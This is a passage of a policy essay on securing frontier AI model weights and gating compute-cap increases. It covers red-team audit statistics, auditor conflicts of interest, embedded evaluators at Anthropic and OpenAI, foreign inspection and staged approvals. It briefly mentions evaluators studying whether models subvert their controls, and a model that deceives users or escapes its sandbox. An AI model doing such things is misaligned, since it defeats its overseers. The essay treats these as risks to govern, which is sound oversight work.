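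Attacks are rarely independent. Testers on one team share tools, training and ideas, and they often abandon a route after a colleague has failed on it. If 20 attacks are variations on four methods, and all the variations on a method succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as four attacks, and the bound is about 53%.

For less extreme cases, statisticians often use a rough correction. If the attacks fall into groups of *m* similar attempts, and *ρ* measures how strongly the results within a group go together, from 0 to 1, then *n* attacks are worth about

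*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. For example, 300 attacks in groups of ten, with *ρ* at 0.5, are worth about 55 independent attacks. The bound rises from 1% to about 5%. Nobody will know *ρ* exactly, but the auditor can reduce it by hiring several teams with different backgrounds and not letting them share results until the end.

Imitating hundreds of complete operations would also be far too expensive. At RAND's maximum budgets, 300 attacks would cost $300 million for OC3 and $3 billion for OC4. Even 20 full OC4 attacks could cost $200 million.

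Testing the layers of protection separately takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole theft. Suppose a thief must get into the network, then reach the weights, then copy them out without triggering an alarm. The auditor gives one set of testers no access, starts a second set inside the network, and starts a third next to the dummy weights. If each set makes 20 attempts and all of them fail, the chance of getting past each layer has an upper bound of about 14%. Multiplying the three bounds gives about 0.3% for the whole theft. Confidence in that figure is lower, at about 86%, because all three bounds have to be correct. Establishing the same bound at the same confidence by testing the whole theft would take more than 700 attempts, all of them failures.

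This calculation is reliable only if the testers' starting positions are realistic. A tester who has just been placed in the network lacks the passwords and knowledge of staff habits that an intruder may have gathered over six months. Some attackers can also avoid the layers altogether, for example by bribing an engineer who has legitimate access to the weights. The auditor should treat 0.3% as an estimate for the routes it tested, and list the routes it did not test.

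No test team can fully reproduce an attack by a leading state. Testers can't lawfully threaten an employee's family or tamper with chips at a foreign factory, and few audits could last long enough to get an agent hired by the developer. The auditor can instead assume that the state has already succeeded at some of these things and give the testers a working insider account, a compromised laptop or an unpublished software flaw. The test then measures how much damage follows, but not how likely the state was to get that far. The regulator would need advice from intelligence agencies to estimate that likelihood.

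A red team can show that protection is inadequate much more easily than it can show that it is adequate. For OC2 and OC3 attackers, a regulator could reasonably rely on test results. For OC4 and OC5, it has to rely more on the design, and should look for several layers that would each stop the attacker even if the others failed.

### How audits go wrong

A developer that picks its own auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that depends on a few large customers has a reason to please them. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant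 business with the companies they assess. There is no evidence that Accenture's work is biased, but the evaluators are right that an outsider would find it hard to tell if it were.

A regulator could choose the auditor itself and pay for the audit through a levy on all developers. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people wait before moving between jobs at a developer and an auditor. They want a body, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, that can inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

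These remedies cannot quickly create more experts. *AI Security Priorities* was written partly by three employees of Irregular, a company that sells security testing and auditing to AI developers. They disclosed that Irregular could benefit from several of the paper's recommendations, and independent reviewers checked it for bias. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. A regulator that excluded everyone with past ties to a developer might be left with auditors who don't understand the systems.

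Some companies lack even an internal check. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 developers' safety policies a score of zero for involving internal auditors. Internal review can be useful but may concentrate on small matters. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that one set of tests had finished three days late and that others had lacked basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic was right to publish these lapses, but it matters much more whether an intruder could steal the weights, and checking deadlines can't establish that.

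The developer can also keep difficult subjects out of the audit. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research study whether its models try to subvert the controls on them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo Research may examine only the models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, and may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised. OpenAI can withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons, but has promised not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

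A regulator should let the auditor widen the audit's scope whenever the auditor finds something worrying. If the developer refuses a request, the auditor should report the refusal. Apollo Research obtained a weaker version of this right, which lets it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Readers will then know that something is missing, though they may not be able to tell how much it matters.

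Redactions cause a similar problem. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

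METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. This is reassuring if the reader trusts METR. Such a statement works less well for weight security, where much of the important evidence has to stay secret because a list of a developer's unrepaired weaknesses would be extremely useful to a thief. The regulator should therefore receive the full audit report and publish only the attacker class, the tests performed, the overall result and the number of serious gaps still open.

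An audit can also go out of date because engineers keep changing the systems. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift" and note that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose engineers make 50 changes a week to the systems that protect the weights, and each change has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking a control. After six months, or 1,300 changes, the chance that at least one has broken a control is about 73%. These figures are invented, but they show why an annual audit is not enough for a training run that lasts months.

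Software can check some controls continuously, such as the speed of outgoing connections and the list of people with access. The regulator could make its approval lapse automatically if a check fails, or if the developer moves the weights to a new site or changes its cloud provider. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to publish the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding when an assumption no longer holds. But continuous checks cover only what their designers thought to measure, and an insider might tamper with them, so the auditor would still have to return unannounced during the training run.

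### Who audits developers now

Anthropic's current policy requires it to obtain an external review if its risk report covers a model that it judges to have crossed its threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review.

To keep the review independent, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Between them, the reviewers see every section of the report, with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. They also judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable.

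The risk reports describe Anthropic's security measures, so a reviewer can comment on weight security. But the policy asks the reviewer to assess the report, not to test the systems it describes. For an earlier review, METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers the February 2026 report, also takes into account five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. It is a serious review of Anthropic's reasoning, but it does not include live tests or red-team attacks on the weights.

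The reviewers also cannot block the decision, because Anthropic's executives make it. The executives then send the report to the board and the Trust, and the external reviewers receive it within a week after that. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, so a negative review could easily arrive a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes the reviews will be finished before the board and the Trust see the report, which would be an improvement. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether the results were safe.

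In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that many risks depend on a company's procedures and controls as much as on the model, and that testers who see only the finished model shortly before release can't examine them. Such testers can't assess weight security either, because a model's answers don't show how well the company guards its weights.

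Anthropic has mostly kept its promise with METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. Its other evaluators have much less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

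OpenAI's arrangements are more limited. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", but Von Arx told reporters that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

None of the announced projects at Anthropic or OpenAI seems to be about weight theft. METR has published reviews of the sections on misalignment and automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, and SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. At OpenAI, Apollo Research and METR are studying misaligned behaviour and whether the company would detect it, Goodfire is examining how models work internally, and Transluce is checking OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR's position inside Anthropic might let it look at security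 practices too, but testing whether they could withstand an attack by a state would require different skills.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that financial regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. A bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change its conduct, whereas Anthropic can continue even if METR publishes a warning.

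The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to independent external auditors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI describing the commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls". This could include weight security, but the four projects that OpenAI has presented as supporting the commitment are about alignment and safeguards.

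State law could strengthen audits. Illinois' SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers, and California's AB 1405 deals with a registry of AI auditors. A registry could make it easier to find qualified auditors and spot conflicts of interest, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to be audited. Neither measure seems to require developers to pass a security audit before training.

| Arrangement | Does it cover weight security? | Can a failed audit stop training? |
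|---|---|---|
| External review under Anthropic's policy | Yes, as described in the risk report, but without live tests | No, Anthropic's executives decide |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Possibly, but no announced project is about theft | No, though METR can publish its findings |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Not in the announced projects | No |
| White House accord | Unclear | No, the accord is voluntary |
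| Illinois SB 315 | Unclear | Apparently not |
| California AB 1405 | Not directly, since it concerns the auditors | No |

California has also taken OpenAI to court. In November, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" at the company. A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose records it would never show an evaluator it works with voluntarily, but usually only after something has gone wrong. For a compute gate, a regulator would need the power to demand those records before the developer moves to more compute, and to refuse approval if the developer withholds them.

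### Inspectors as a security risk

Anyone who audits weight security becomes another insider, because they learn where the weights are, who can reach them and which defences are weak. If one firm audits several developers, its files may be more valuable to a thief than any single developer's. The regulator should therefore require auditors to protect this information at least as well as the developer protects its weights.

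Anthropic already treats its evaluators as a possible source of leaks. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds the model architecture from METR because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will generally try to share the architecture when the need is serious enough. The METR team also works separately from METR researchers on other Anthropic projects, who can't see its work. A company that takes such precautions with an American nonprofit will worry far more about inspectors from a rival state.

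An international agreement needs some foreign inspection. Other members will want evidence that a developer's weights cannot reach a country outside the agreement, and that the developer's government has not moved a copy to a secret site. They may not trust an audit by that government. But some of the security experts they send may report to an intelligence service, and a list of the faults they find would help that service steal the weights later.

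Foreign inspectors could avoid much of this risk by not looking for faults. The developer's government could commission the red-team attacks, and the inspectors could confirm a few measurable facts, such as where the weights are and how fast data can leave. The other members would have less evidence that the whole system was secure, but they would also learn less about how to defeat it.

Arms inspectors use managed access, an arrangement in which the host may restrict what they see but must offer another way to answer their question. To confirm a limit on outgoing data, for example, inspectors could attach a meter that measures only the amount of data passing through the outgoing cable. The host could cover the rest of the equipment, and the inspectors would leave their phones and storage devices outside. They wouldn't need to read the traffic or enter the room where engineers work.

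Inspectors can choose which connections to measure at the last minute, so that the host cannot prepare only the ones that will be checked. Random checks are good at detecting widespread carelessness. If ten of 100 connections break the limit, measuring 25 at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But random checks are poor at detecting a single fast connection, which is all a thief needs. If only one of the 100 breaks the limit, the same sample has a 25% chance of finding it.

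Inspectors from several countries could make both spying and cheating harder by working as a team, accompanied by the host's staff, so that nobody was alone with the equipment. The meter might be a bugging device, or the host might have altered it to give false readings. To guard against both, the inspectors and the host could build several identical meters together, choose one at random to install, and take others apart to look for tampering. Countries could still collude, and each inspector would remember what they saw.

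Technical verification could reduce how much inspectors need to see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes using a chip's protected memory to run only code that both sides have approved, without revealing either side's secrets to the other. The developer might load its weights, the inspectors might load their tests, and the chip would release only the results. Inspectors could also use the chip to confirm that the tested weights match those the developer uses, which would prevent the developer from presenting a weaker or safer model for inspection.

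Scher and Thiergart caution that existing chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states, which could forge the results if they extracted a chip's secret key. They expect most of the technical methods they examined to need years of research, but note that physical inspections could start sooner and often replace them. This is awkward for an early agreement, whose members would have to give inspectors more access where they can't rely on chips.

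Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which have worked in other agreements and could reveal a secret copy that no meter would detect. Members would have to protect employees who reported violations by their own government, which a state determined to cheat would probably not do.

Keeping the weights at only a few sites would make these audits much easier. If a developer keeps them at three data centres with five outgoing connections each, inspectors can meter all 15 connections instead of sampling them. With 40 similar sites, they would need 200 meters, many more visits and many more inspectors, each of whom might be a spy. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. Inspectors there could then monitor all use of the model, unless the weights were stolen and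 copies were running elsewhere without their knowledge.

A slow outgoing connection would also help enforce a compute limit. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into small groups, of 128 for example, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Each group could still answer users in text, but it could not efficiently join other groups in a large training run. The slow connections would also delay a thief copying the weights, so the same inspection could provide evidence about both weight security and the compute limit. However, an approved training run needs fast connections between its chips, so the limit there would have to apply to connections leaving the site.

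Concentrating the weights has disadvantages too. Thieves would know which sites to target, and a fire or an attack on one site could destroy much of a developer's work. Customers in other countries would depend on a service that the host government could cut off. But a few well-defended sites are probably easier to secure than dozens of ordinary ones, and during an approved training run the developer doesn't need the weights anywhere else, apart from a protected backup.

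## Deciding on one compute step: a worked example

In this invented case, governments have capped training runs at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a developer asks to train its next model with 10²⁸. Forecasters expect the model to cross a threshold at which the regulator requires SL4, the security level meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers. Auditors find that the developer has reached only SL3. It needs nine months to install and test the missing controls, and twelve months to get its misuse safeguards ready. The training run takes four months.

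If only the security controls must come before training, the run starts in month 9 and ends in month 13. The safeguards are ready by month 12, so the developer can release the model in month 13. If the safeguards must also come before training, the run starts in month 12 and the developer can release the model in month 16, three months later than under the first rule.

For other cases, let *s* be the months of security work, *m* the months of work on misuse safeguards and *t* the months of training. Both kinds of preparation begin at once. If only security must come first, the earliest possible release is in month

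max(*s* + *t*, *m*)

If both must come first, it is in month

max(*s*, *m*) + *t*

| Security ready | Safeguards ready | Release if only security comes first | Release if both come first | Cost of the stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 9 | Month 12 | Month 13 | Month 16 | 3 months |
| Month 15 | Month 12 | Month 19 | Month 19 | None |
| Month 9 | Month 18 | Month 18 | Month 22 | 4 months |

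The stricter rule causes no delay when security takes longest, because the safeguards are ready before training could start. When the safeguards take much longer than security, it delays release by four months, which is the length of the training run and the longest delay it can cause. But under the looser rule, the finished model would in that case sit unreleased for five months, exposed to theft and to pressure for an early release.

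The delay may be shorter than three months in this case, because a developer can't finish its safeguards without the model. Suppose two of the twelve months are spent tuning and testing safeguards on the finished model, and the stricter rule requires only the other ten months of work before training. Release would then come in month 15 under the looser rule and month 16 under the stricter one. A few users could start earlier. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access to Astra's cyber capabilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure.

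The nine-month estimate for security matters more than the choice between the rules. If the work took 15 months, release under the looser rule would come six months later, which is twice the delay that the stricter rule adds. A regulator should therefore check the estimate carefully before spending much time arguing about the order of the work.

### The possible decisions

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) expects governments to raise a compute cap in gradual steps once certain conditions hold. At each step, the regulator could approve the training run, refuse it, allow a smaller one, or allow training at one isolated site without release.

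| Decision | What must be true | Evidence needed | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the full run | SL4 controls work everywhere the developer will keep the weights | Audit results for the finished controls and a recent forecast | The forecast is too low, or a control fails during the run |
| Refuse for now | No smaller or more restricted run would meet the developer's needs at an acceptable risk | A list of gaps, with a test and a date for each | The developer trains in secret, or countries outside the regime catch up |
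| Allow a smaller step | The smaller model will probably stay below the threshold that requires SL4 | A separate forecast for the smaller run, and tests during it | Better methods make the model more capable than its compute suggests |
| Allow one isolated site, without release | The site already meets SL4, and no copy of the weights will leave it | Attacks on the site, and a count of copies and connections | The model causes harm inside the company, or the regulator gives in and allows its release |

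The regulator cannot approve the full run today, but it could approve a start in month 9 if auditors confirm by then that the controls work. This conditional approval would let the developer order chips and plan its staffing. It should also require a new forecast. If better methods triple effective compute each year, a run of 10²⁸ FLOP in month 9 will have about 2.3 times the effective compute of the run the forecasters assessed. To keep the run within the original forecast, the regulator would have to reduce it to about 4.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

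A refusal is useful only if the regulator can enforce it. Belfield suggests that governments halt runs that break the rules and let only companies that accept oversight accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. The refusal should list exactly what the developer has to fix, so that the regulator can't add new demands nine months later without good reason.

A smaller step might be 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 36 days at the same pace. If the developer trained its last model a year ago, then with better methods the smaller run would have about nine times that model's effective compute, and the full run about 30 times. The smaller run is acceptable under SL3 only if forecasters think a ninefold increase will leave the model below the threshold. Later training of the same model must count towards the smaller limit, or the developer could reach 10²⁸ FLOP with the weights still protected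 only at SL3.

The isolated site suits a developer that has one very secure data centre but weaker security elsewhere. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues keeps each group of systems with direct access to the weights inside a single facility. The site also has to be large enough for the training run. Belfield expects a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP to need tens of millions of chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100, so a run one-twentieth that size might still need a million or more.

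Training would take ten months instead of four if the secure site had only 40% of the chips the developer planned to use. If the site were ready today, the run would end in month 10, three months sooner than if the developer waited for SL4 everywhere. If the site needed four months of work first, the run would end in month 14, and waiting would be faster by a month.

The site would still have to pass a separate containment test, because the draft standard includes no measures specifically for a misaligned model. The regulator would also have to decide what the developer's staff may use the model for. If staff may use it to design the next model, the developer could gain a great deal without releasing anything.

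In this case, the regulator should probably refuse the full run until the SL4 controls work. Meanwhile, it could allow the threefold run if forecasters are confident about the threshold. The results would improve the forecast for the full run, and the developer's researchers would not have to stop for nine months. OpenAI worked in a similar order in August 2026.

### A precedent from nuclear power

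Nuclear regulators already give permission in stages and withdraw it when security fails. Japan's regulator gave safety approval to two reactors at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2017, according to Newsday (2023). The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was making final preparations to restart them when the regulator found serious security lapses.

World Nuclear News' *NRA lifts ban on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fuel activities* reports that the lapses included the unauthorised use of an ID card. In March 2021, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) rated them "red", the worst of four grades, and suspended inspections that TEPCO needed before it could load fuel into one reactor. A month later, the NRA banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant until additional inspections confirmed that security had improved. In the 2022 fiscal year, it increased its regular inspections of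 the plant's physical protection and carried out supplementary ones. It lifted the ban in December 2023, after 32 months.

TEPCO restarted one of the reactors in January 2026. The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026) describes the planned stages. The regulator first approved withdrawing the control rods, which suppress the nuclear reaction. TEPCO would then raise the output gradually, shut the reactor down to inspect the equipment, and get the regulator's final confirmation before commercial operation. According to The Straits Times' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO’s recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*, alarms interrupted this schedule twice, and commercial operation began on 16 April, nearly two months late.

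A compute regulator could copy three features of this case. Having safety approval did not exempt the plant from fixing its poor security. The ban ended once inspectors had confirmed the improvements, rather than on a fixed date. TEPCO's plan included a shutdown for inspection even if nothing went wrong, so nobody had to justify stopping.

The comparison is weaker for theft. Inspectors can count nuclear fuel and notice that some is missing, but copying weights leaves the originals in place. A regulator that took a month to ban the movement of fuel may have lost none in that time, whereas a thief might need only hours to copy the weights.

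### Keeping the approval valid

The regulator could enforce its approval through the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that need a time-limited cryptographic licence for very large training runs. The regulator would stop a run by not renewing its licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that can do only a set amount of computation before they need a new licence, and warns that someone might forge the licences. If each licence covered 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer in this example would need a new one every 12 days. Without such chips, the regulator would have to order the developer to stop, then send inspectors to check that it had.

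The regulator should require capability tests during the run. If it scheduled one each time the model's compute doubled from 10²⁷ FLOP, the tests would fall on about days 12, 24, 48 and 96. The first would be rather late, because a year of improvements in methods could let the new model match the old one after four days. A test in the first week would show whether the methods had improved as much as the forecasters assumed.

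The developer should also have to report any suspected breach within a day, including one at a supplier. It would have a strong financial reason not to, because a ten-day suspension of a $3 billion run could waste $250 million of computing time. If a concealed breach has a 25% chance of being discovered later, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $1 billion to outweigh that loss. The regulator should let employees report to it directly, and should not fine developers for promptly reporting honest mistakes.

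The approval should specify in advance what happens after each kind of failure. For example:

- If a control fails but there is no sign that anyone exploited it, the developer pauses the run, repairs the control and has a tester attack it again.
- If an intruder may have reached systems that hold the weights, the developer also cuts their outside connections. The regulator decides when training may resume.
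- If a test shows that the model is more capable than forecast, training stops until the regulator has decided whether SL4 is still enough.
- If someone has stolen the weights, the approval ends. The developer must apply again, and the new forecast must assume that the thief has the model.

A regulator also has to expect false alarms. If a daily check wrongly signals a failure 1% of the time, it has about a 70% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 120 days. The second alarm at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa came from a damaged part rather than the electrical leak it indicated, and power generation resumed ten days later. An automatic pause should therefore be short, and should become a longer suspension only if investigators can't rule out a real failure. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts would be a good starting point.

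Suspending training leaves the existing weights in place. If training stops on day 48, the latest checkpoint will have used 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times the old cap. Stelling and colleagues quote a version of Anthropic's policy that allowed the company to store a model if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Under a rule like that, a developer whose security had failed would have to repair it or delete the checkpoint.

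Immediate deletion would waste a great deal of money if the repair took only a week. The regulator could instead have the developer delete all but two copies, encrypt these, disconnect them from every network, and split the key so that neither the developer nor the regulator could decrypt them alone. If the repair missed its deadline, the developer would have to delete these copies too.

Once someone has stolen the weights, deleting the original no longer protects anyone and may hurt defenders. Commey points out that releasing a model does little for adversaries who probably have an equivalent already, but can do more for defenders who don't. A public release would also help opportunistic criminals, who usually have no other way to get the model. So the regulator should instead consider giving access to selected defenders, who could use the model to look for the flaws the thief is likely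 to exploit.

Governments would also have to look for use of the stolen copy. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two approaches: detecting prohibited work, such as developing biological weapons, or verifying that chips run only approved models. Both would require monitoring ordinary AI use as well as training, and neither would cover a data centre outside the regime.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that delay helps countries outside the regime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a rival that starts six months behind and at first gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops completely, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less left to learn from the leader as it gets closer. A nine-month wait would end three months before the rival caught up, and a twelve-month wait would end just as it did.

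The rival's computing power also keeps growing. After the leader has paused for two years, a rival still six months behind would need only 5.7 months to catch up. If the developer in the example applied then, even the nine-month wait would be too long. Gan's figures come from an illustrative scenario based partly on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. But the effect is plausible for any country that keeps buying chips.

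The best reply is that a developer can avoid most of the waiting by building its SL4 controls during the halt, when it cannot start a larger run anyway, and applying when the controls are nearly ready. Better security also slows the rival. By Gan's equations, if knowledge spread half as fast, the rival would need about 15 months to catch up instead of 12. Weight security would prevent only part of that spread, but the equations have no separate term for stolen weights, which could close the gap at once.

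The delay is also worthwhile only if the developer uses it well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats about a year of delay as acceptable and asks whether safety research could reduce the risk enough in that time. The answer depends on how productive such research is, which nobody has measured. The result of nine months' work on security controls is easier to predict, since auditors already know which controls are missing and can test them once they are finished. A regulator therefore has a better case for delaying training for security work than for open-ended safety research.

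If a country outside the regime still came close to overtaking its members, those members would need a way to respond. Finke would let a member withdraw because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The training run in this example also takes four months, so a member could give notice on the day a run began and be free of the cap when the run ended.

Another objection is that costly security favours large companies. A $1 billion facility would be 5% of a developer's $20 billion budget but half of a $2 billion one, and companies that already had such facilities might lobby for stricter requirements than their models needed. Belfield answers that complying with regulation would cost little compared with developing a frontier model, and that only a few companies can afford frontier training runs anyway. That answer is convincing for audits and paperwork, but less so for SL5 facilities,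 which Nevo expects to cost tens of billions of dollars.

A better answer is to let smaller developers rent space in secure facilities. The regulator could require the owners of approved sites to offer that space on equal terms. Tenants would still have to trust a landlord who might be a competitor, so governments might need to own some of the sites. The rule should also exempt developers below the cap, who would otherwise pay for protection their models don't need.

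Finally, people may mistake an approval for proof that the model is safe. A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still train a model that deceives its users or escapes its sandbox. Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy any condition for raising the cap, and doesn't consider any single condition sufficient. If security were the only formal test, companies would have a reason to neglect everything the test didn't cover.

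The regulator can reduce this risk by issuing separate approvals. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies the design of an aircraft and separately approves its manufacture. A developer could similarly need separate approvals for the security of its weights, containment, evidence about the model's behaviour, and release. Each approval should list the risks it covers and its expiry date, and the regulator could forbid the developer from advertising the model as "approved" on the basis of the weight-security approval.
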